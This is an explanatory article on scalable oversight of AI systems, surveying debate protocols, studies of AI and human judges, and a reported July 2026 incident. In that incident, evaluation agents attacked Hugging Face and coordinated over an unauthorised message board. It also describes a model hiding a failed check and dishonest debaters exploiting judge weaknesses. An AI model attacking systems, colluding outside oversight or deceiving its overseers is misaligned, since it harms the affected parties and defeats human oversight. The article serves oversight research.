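Claude agreed with people most about personal details that the chatbot had made up, which a judge can point to in the text. People agreed with each other least about speech patterns "designed" to seem human, because they had to judge the purpose of a casual phrase. Two of the AI judges reached an agreement of only 0.24 on the same rule. Agreement tended to be lower when judges had to decide what purpose the text served rather than what it contained.

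The trend isn't uniform, since people agreed almost perfectly on the rule about tactics that prolong a conversation, which also concerns purpose. With 20 responses per rule, one changed verdict moves the agreement between people by 5 percentage points. All of the rules apply to text, and the same judges didn't label both logged events and intentions in either this study or the deception study, so how agreement changes between the two remains untested.

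The results on flattery are a reason not to rely on AI judges to expose each other's errors. The three judges agreed well with each other, and so did the people, but the judges' agreement with the people was only 0.33 to 0.44. If we take people's view of excessive praise as the standard, a panel of these judges would make many mistakes with little disagreement to reveal them. The judges' figures come from a different and larger sample, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

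The three judges disagreed about single responses but ranked the tested chatbots in nearly the same order across all the rules, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of the relevant responses for using tactics to prolong the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%. An overseer could therefore trust such judges more to compare two systems than to decide whether one response broke a rule.

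An overseer can reduce the disagreement by splitting a label into parts. In one of Asad and colleagues' examples of deception, a model's reasoning concludes that a required check failed and that the failure should be hidden, but its final answer states that the check succeeded. The overseer can confirm from records that the check failed and that the answer claimed success, but has to interpret the reasoning to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Two monitors that disagree about whether the model was deceptive may well agree on the two recorded facts, which may be enough to reject the work.

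### The Hugging Face investigations

An incident in July 2026 shows how the same division works when several organisations investigate. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published reports on the incident.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had likely been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI was therefore not the only source for the claim that the attack happened. A victim and the operator of the attacking system can compare times and actions from their own records. If the records match, a fault in one company's logging is unlikely to explain what they show.

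In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Another investigator with the same logs can recount the messages, and a disagreement over the total should be easy to trace to a missing file or a different counting rule. But if several investigators rely on logs from one company, matching totals don't show that the logs are complete.

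METR also found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Checking this number requires the logs and a definition of joining. An agent that only passed on a message might count under one definition but not another, so investigators could agree on what each agent did and still disagree about the total.

The agents' motive is much harder to check. METR inferred from what the agents did and wrote that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. A message in which an agent states its aim shows only that the agent wrote it. The stated aim may not be what drove the action, and other agents may have acted for other reasons. OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, had become harder to monitor.

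Investigators can test a claim about motive by looking for actions that the competing explanations predict differently. For example, an agent that wanted the answers should use them once it has them, while one that wanted to understand the scoring might ignore them and keep examining the scorer. If two investigators agree beforehand on which actions would support each explanation, they can search the logs for those actions, and at least part of their dispute becomes a question about recorded events.

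## How does debate reduce a dispute to something the judge can check?

An overseer who receives long, conflicting reports from two AI systems may not have time to read either. In Irving and colleagues' debate protocol, the systems take turns making short statements, and each exchange narrows the dispute until one small claim remains for the judge to check.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters advise a person on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists every beach and temperature. All the possible statements and replies form a huge tree, but the judge sees only one path through it. A debater that abandons its line of argument, for instance by proposing Hawaii, loses.

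### A dispute over 1,024 entries

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, add up a ledger with 1,024 entries. A gives the total as $51,300 and B as $51,200. The judge asks each system for the totals of entries 1–512 and entries 513–1,024. Both give $25,200 for entries 1–512, so they drop that half and split the other the same way.

| Round | Entries still in dispute | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
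| Start | 1–1,024 | $51,300 | $51,200 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | $26,100 | $26,000 |
| 2 | 513–768 | $12,900 | $12,800 |
| 3 | 641–768 | $6,700 | $6,600 |
| 4 | 641–704 | $3,200 | $3,100 |
| 5 | 673–704 | $1,700 | $1,600 |
| 6 | 689–704 | $900 | $800 |
| 7 | 697–704 | $480 | $380 |
| 8 | 697–700 | $290 | $190 |
| 9 | 699–700 | $190 | $90 |
| 10 | 700 | $140 | $40 |

In every round, each system's two subtotals must add up to the total it gave before, which the judge can check with one addition. If the systems' totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ too, so a disagreement remains in every round. After ten rounds, the judge looks up entry 700. A million entries would take 20 rounds, and a billion would take 30.

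Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting the prime numbers in a large range. One debater gives a count for each half of the range, and the other picks the half whose count it believes is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left, which the judge tests.

If entry 700 is $40, B wins, but its total could still be wrong. Suppose both systems read entry 12 as $80 when it is $30. The debate never reaches entry 12, because the systems agree on it, and B wins with a total $50 too high. Debate only examines points the debaters disagree on, so it can't expose errors they share.

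The procedure fails if nobody can check the last entry. If the page with entry 700 is missing, the judge has no reason to choose $140 over $40, or $40 over $140, even after ten rounds of correct arithmetic. If the page is there but the bookkeeper wrote $140 for a $40 receipt, the judge will side with the system that repeats the mistake.

A misreading by the judge is just as damaging, because the verdict on all 1,024 entries depends on a single one. A judge who misreads 5% of entries can get more than 5% of verdicts wrong, because a dishonest system can choose where to put its false figure. It does best to choose an entry the judge is likely to misread, such as one with a smudged digit or a refund that looks like a payment. Adding more judges won't help much, because the same smudged digit is likely to mislead all of them.

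### What the complexity result claims

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to ask which problems a judge could settle with the help of debate. A judge who sees only an answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in NP, the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is determining whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

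The extra power comes from letting the opponent reply. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question q after hearing argument x and reply y. In a debate with one statement each, the defender can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The first debater can win a debate of one argument and one reply if there is some argument x that the judge accepts for every reply y. Longer debates add more pairs of "there is" and "for every", and debates whose length can grow with the question can decide every problem in PSPACE. For example, counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by testing every number would take about 10³⁰ tests, but a debate about the count takes 100 rounds and a single test.

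The result assumes optimal play, where both debaters always make the best possible statement. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater would have to know the correct counts, which may take more computation than any real machine can do. The result also assumes that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" illustrated the idea with a game about images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, saw only a few pixels of each image. An honest player and a liar saw the whole image and took turns revealing genuine pixels to the judge.

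| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% partly because a committed liar leaves the judge with two digits to choose from instead of ten. Comparing 59.4% with 74.4% is fairer, since the judge still had to choose among all ten. But Irving and colleagues did give the committed liar one advantage by counting an image as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

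Although the pixels were all genuine, the judge could still misinterpret them. Successful lies exploited a weakness in the judge, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were more scattered.

### Cross-examination

A debater can also avoid being caught by changing what its words mean. Suppose the ledger debate splits the year into months, and one payment left the company on January 31 but cleared on February 1. A dishonest debater can date the payment by when it left if the debate turns to January, or by when it cleared if the debate turns to February. It can then defend either monthly total, even though its yearly total counts the payment twice.

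*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) recounts that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination to stop this. The honest debater asks a separate copy of its opponent which month the payment counts toward. The copy hasn't seen which month the debate went on to examine, so it can't tell which answer will help. If the copy answers "January", the honest debater challenges the February total. If the opponent then counts the payment in February, the judge can see the contradiction.

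An experimenter can make such a copy of a language model by running the same model again without the later messages. The question should have a definite answer, such as a month or a number, because an honest system might answer a vague question in two different ways.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long to write out in a debate. The debater has to commit to one complete solution because its opponent can question copies of the debater about any part of it.

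Barnes and Christiano made other changes to the debate rules after trials in which people played the debaters and argued over physics questions that confuse most non-experts. Dishonest players avoided questions by calling them ambiguous. A dishonest player who went first could also set up a misleading framework and fill it in with true statements. The new rules therefore required both players to give their answers and supporting claims at the same time. Each player then objected to particular claims, and the debate followed one disputed objection at a time, down to a fixed depth.

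### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest system in the ledger dispute can compute every subtotal, so it can always identify which half to follow. In other disputes, a debater may detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of x. The honest debater can quickly learn that x is not prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

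The argument only has to cover numbers up to the square root of x. Suppose they are divided into ten ranges and exactly one contains a factor. The honest debater can only guess which. If it guesses right, its opponent divides that range into ten again. After three rounds, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the honest debater has guessed right every time, and after a wrong guess it is attacking a true claim.

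Letting the honest debater win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but few disputes have such a shortcut. Obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier practical trials, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

### Writing out every step

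In doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the system defending an answer (the prover) can't hide a flaw in a step that is hard to examine. The simplest version uses cross-examination and works as follows:

1. The prover writes out every step of its work.
2. The challenger reads the steps and names one that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and the challenger wins if the step is wrong.

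In the ledger, the prover would write 1,024 running totals. If the challenger named line 700, the judge would add entry 700 to the total in line 699 and compare the result with the prover's total in line 700.

"Doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task with *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation on the order of *T* log *T*, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

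Since people often disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a version of debate for uncertain judgments. In their example, the prover reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as badly designed. It must state how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters judge the decision, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

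This version works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in these probabilities. When each of them changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than *K*δ, for some constant *K*. A plan that fails if any one of 1,000 judgments goes wrong has a *K* of about 1,000. If each judgment has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the plan fails 63% of the time.

The number of human judgments grows with *K*², and even a fixed number can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million answers to the disputed question, so nobody could run the protocol as written. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to prove a theorem, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many answers a practical version would need.

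A more basic limitation is that a person must be able, in principle, to check the whole written argument. For a large software change, the prover would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

A debate can narrow a dispute step by step until it rests on a fact the judge can check. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reviewing system that claims a function returns the wrong value. The programming system traces the function, and the dispute narrows to one call to a library (a collection of ready-made code) and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge only has to look up the version. But the debate reaches that question only if the reviewing system can tell where the fault lies.

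### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They call this number the debate query complexity of the problem.

In their protocol, the prover writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, each with two inputs and one output. The challenger names an operation that it considers wrong. If there are *m* operations, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which one the challenger named. Three more bits give its claimed output and its two inputs, so the total is

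log₂ *m* + 3

For a million operations, this is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on all *n* input bits, no debate can settle it with fewer than log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing bits at random could save at most about three.

For a million-bit input, a judge needs at least around 20 bits, and this can rise with the number of operations. A computation with a trillion operations would take up to 43 bits by this method, which is still a tiny share of the work. The paper's conclusion that around 20 bits are enough, however complex the problem, is therefore too strong.

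Even a single bit can take a lot of work to check. It could be the answer to whether a study's method was sound, which might take an expert a day to decide. Small error rates also matter, because a judge with a 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits has a 21% chance of misreading at least one, and any of them could change the verdict. The theory also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough for realistic debaters.

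### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate tackles obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger becomes an estimator, which gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
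3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol compares the estimator's probability for the original claim with the one that its new probabilities imply. The prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the difference correctly and loses points if it didn't.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

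In the prime-number example, the estimator can give "x is prime" a probability of 0 and each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%. These numbers are consistent because the estimator also assigns a probability of 1 to exactly one subclaim being false. To gain points, the prover needs a range for which 90% is clearly too high or too low, but it can't locate the factor either. If it picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the factor, as long as the prover can't detect any miscalibration in its probabilities.

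Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs only a limited amount of computation beyond what the prover uses. However, their bound grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. A trained model might need much less, but the proof only supports arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time.

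The estimator could also make a correct argument look doubtful by slightly understating the probability of each subclaim. Suppose the argument has ten subclaims that must all be true. The estimator gives each one a 95% chance of being true and assumes that no two fail together, which implies a 10 × 5% = 50% chance that the conclusion is false. Yet each subclaim's probability is only 5 percentage points too low, so the honest prover gains little by challenging any of them.

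This is why the protocol needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ · ε

The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. Now suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be flawed to remove the majority. To reject the claim with certainty, the estimator must therefore give the average supporting study at least a one-in-four chance of being flawed, so ρ = 4. The honest prover can gain much more from challenging a doubt that large.

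Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the debate reaches a human judgment. If the argument is stable, an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that minimum is 1/4,096, which could be hard to tell from noise when developers train debaters on the results.

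If an argument is unstable, the estimator can win even though the argument is correct, so a long mathematical proof in which every step is essential might lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one with a hidden flaw. They also corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong instead of conditional probabilities.

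### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable arguments with simpler rules. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The challenger then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it, until a person judges the last one.

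Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method. If there is no majority, the prover must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false claim. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, a single misreported one would overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. With a limit of ρ = 4, the argument with 66 papers passes and the one with 50 loses.

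For other kinds of argument, the challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*_i of zero or more. It makes the total weight as small as possible under the condition that

Σ *t*_i ≥ 1

over every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The smallest possible total is the argument's sensitivity, and it plays the same role as ρ in the stability assumption. The challenger picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the prover must have misreported at least one of these sets, so the chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/ρ.

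The chance of exposing a dishonest prover over *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this lower bound is 1/64, and about 190 repeated debates would catch the prover 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims in each of the three rounds, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments.

This calculation assumes a perfect judge. If one loss is enough to reject the prover, and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest prover has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. Repeated debates would then need a more lenient rule, such as rejecting the prover only if it loses more often than the judge's known error rate would explain.

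The protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each individual question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy against any opponent, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that has adapted to the particular prover.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers. The judge and an honest challenger together need on the order of ρ^*d* answers, which saves nothing for some arguments. For example, the exact ledger total depends on both halves being right, so ρ = 2, and ten rounds require on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers, as many as there are entries. Plain debate needs only one lookup because the honest system can work out which half is wrong. To save the judge's time, the overseer therefore needs either a debater that can locate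 the error or an argument that holds despite small errors.

### When the advantage is knowledge

Most of this theory assumes that an AI system can compute more than its judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the system's advantage is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical computer. AI systems are therefore unlikely to solve the hardest cases in NP, let alone PSPACE. When AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned regularities in the proteins that nature produces.

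This objection is strong against relying on the PSPACE result but weaker against doubly-efficient debate, which doesn't require the honest debater to solve such problems. A system that reads a million-line log in a minute has a large advantage over a person, even though the task is easy by the standards of complexity theory.

Lechner and colleagues also study what debaters can learn when they don't know how the judge will respond to their arguments. The debaters see only the verdicts, not the correct answers. In one constructed case, opposing debaters can be wrong on half of all questions, no matter how many they debate, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

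In another case, the usual worst-case scoring doesn't penalise a challenger for leaving false answers unchallenged, because the challenger might face arguments that it can't refute whatever it does. The prover then keeps winning with a false answer and never learns that it is false. On average, the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds. When the challenger's score leaves out the debates it couldn't have won, the debaters make at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

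Errors by the judge lead to more mistakes here than false answers do in ordinary online learning. If cooperating debaters with a perfect judge would make up to *d* mistakes before learning the right answers, then with *k* wrong verdicts they can make on the order of *k* · *d*. For *d* = 20 and ten wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 200. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* false ones, the best methods make about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases constructed for proofs, so they don't predict how often real debaters would be wrong.

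If the AI system's advantage is knowledge, the debate may end on a claim that the judge can't check by inspecting one step. For example, a system might claim that a company's payments are fraudulent, based on a pattern it has learned from thousands of other ledgers. Its opponent can narrow the dispute to whether 90% of companies with this pattern have committed fraud. To check that, the judge needs the outcomes of past cases. A random sample of 100 properly investigated cases would measure the rate to within about 6 percentage points.

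Some disputes end in a claim that can be checked, but only with a measurement that could take months, such as a laboratory experiment to test a claim about a protein's shape. If nobody has investigated such cases and the overseer can't do so, the judge has only the systems' conflicting claims to go on.

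## Do judges find the right answer after a debate?

Real debaters don't argue perfectly and real judges make mistakes, so researchers run debates on questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right.

### Judges who can't see the text

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the story.

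The debaters could quote from the story. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Both debaters therefore knew in advance which quotations would pass, and the judge didn't have to take either one's word for them. But verification showed only that the words were in the story. A debater could still quote a character who was lying, or stop just before a sentence that changed the meaning. The judge then depended on the other debater to quote what was missing.

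| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

Random guessing would be right half the time. In consultancy, the single AI system argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, which partly explains why judges did poorly there. Khan and colleagues also selected their human judges, keeping 21 of 30 recruits based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, without considering whether those verdicts were correct.

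Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasiveness apparently helped a debater more when it defended the right answer, while a consultant defending the wrong answer had no opponent to rebut it.

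### Lacking a document or lacking a skill

When a story is hidden from the judge, the judge lacks only information, and one verified sentence may supply it. Similarly, if an overseer hasn't seen a test log, a verified line from the log can settle whether a test failed. A capability gap is harder to close. Suppose the overseer has the whole program but can't tell whether two parts of it could overwrite each other's data. Quoting the program provides no new information, and the overseer has to assess every new argument with the same limited skill that caused the problem.

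Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four AI models as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better on these sets after a debate than with neither a debate nor the article. But all four did better when they read the article themselves than after a debate. An overseer who has time to read the log should therefore read it instead of following a debate about it.

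In the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions without an article, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching debates, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected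 more right ones.

Debate may not raise overall accuracy if it leads judges to catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. For example, if 84% of answers are right, and judges accept 5 percentage points fewer of those but catch 20 points more of the wrong ones, accuracy loses 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 points and gains 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, a net loss of 1 point. An overseer might still prefer debate, since wrongly approving an answer often does more harm than checking a correct one twice.

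### A critic that knows better than the judge

By May 2026, researchers had a more specific explanation of when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

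The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Program tests and hidden answer grids determined which solutions were correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was right.

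| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
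| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain halved to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, but it remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Since both conditions failed in both pairs, the experiment can't show which one mattered more. They also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

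Critics helped when they were better than the judge at the judge's own task. The gap in problem-solving ability poorly predicted whether a critic would help. Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss 120B each solved about 9 percentage points more of the programming tasks than their judges did, but only the Qwen judge benefited from the critic.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's score improved and ended within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge probably missed many of the errors the critic missed. An overseer can check beforehand whether a critic is worth using by testing the critic and the judge on the same cases with known answers and comparing their scores.

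Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they saw the later rebuttals. This counts less against the theory than it would if the protocol had made each round narrow the dispute to a smaller claim.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Stories and puzzles rarely touch on what judges already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific papers, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. As judges, they recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The debaters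 and consultant had reference sources to cite.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped the mainstream judges most, with final accuracy 15.2 points higher than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for the sceptics. But both groups gained about 7 points from debate relative to their own starting points. The 15.2-point gap is largely due to how badly consultancy misled the mainstream judges.

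Only 49% of the judges who started with the right answer still gave it after talking to a consultant who defended a false one. Debate was safer, but it changed the minds of only 33% of wrong judges with high initial confidence, compared with 62% of those with low confidence.

The judges were also overconfident after both protocols. If we treat their confidence ratings as probabilities, their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would have had an error of 0.25, slightly worse than the judges' error after debate but much better than their error after consultancy.

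In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues deliberately included many judges who started out wrong. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Someone with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, will probably also misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated those aircraft. About half of the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5.

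The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. In the experiment where a single judge answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages imply that only about 92 people took part in the single-judge experiment, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about 10 points either way. The result is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but not that the judges ended up more accurate than chance. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the consultancy group started 10 points higher and had less room to improve. The groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance at these sample sizes.

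In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether people had learned something they could apply elsewhere. Participants read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the debated statement, but again not significantly more often than chance.

### AI judges that mostly knew the answer

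AI judges in the same study were much more accurate at the start because they probably knew many of the facts from training. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading a debate when they were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
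| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Among judges given a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These numbers are hard to interpret because they told the judges both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false answer may just have been playing its assigned role.

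Rahman and colleagues had better results with personas. Their AI judges were right after a debate 78.5% of the time when they imitated particular kinds of people, and 69.8% of the time when they didn't. The two studies used different claims and models, so it is unclear which difference explains the different results.

### Why the results differ

The studies are easier to compare by the share of the judge's initial errors that the debate removed. A judge whose accuracy rises from 60% to 88% has eliminated 28 of 40 errors per 100 questions, or 70%. The shares below subtract any new errors from those removed. For Khan and colleagues, the starting accuracy comes from judges who answered without help.

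| Judges | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Start | After debate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | The story | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | The story | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Probably little | 84.8% | 90.4% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Specialist knowledge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | Reference sources and specialist knowledge | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
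| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Probably little | 85.3% | 78.9% | −43% |

Debate removed the largest share of errors when the debaters had a document the judge had never seen and a program verified their quotations from it. Carro and colleagues' debaters also knew things their human judges didn't, but they argued from their own knowledge, so a judge who doubted a claim could check it only against what the other debater said. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite sources, but their judges had opinions of their own, and a citation is harder to assess than a quotation that a program has verified.

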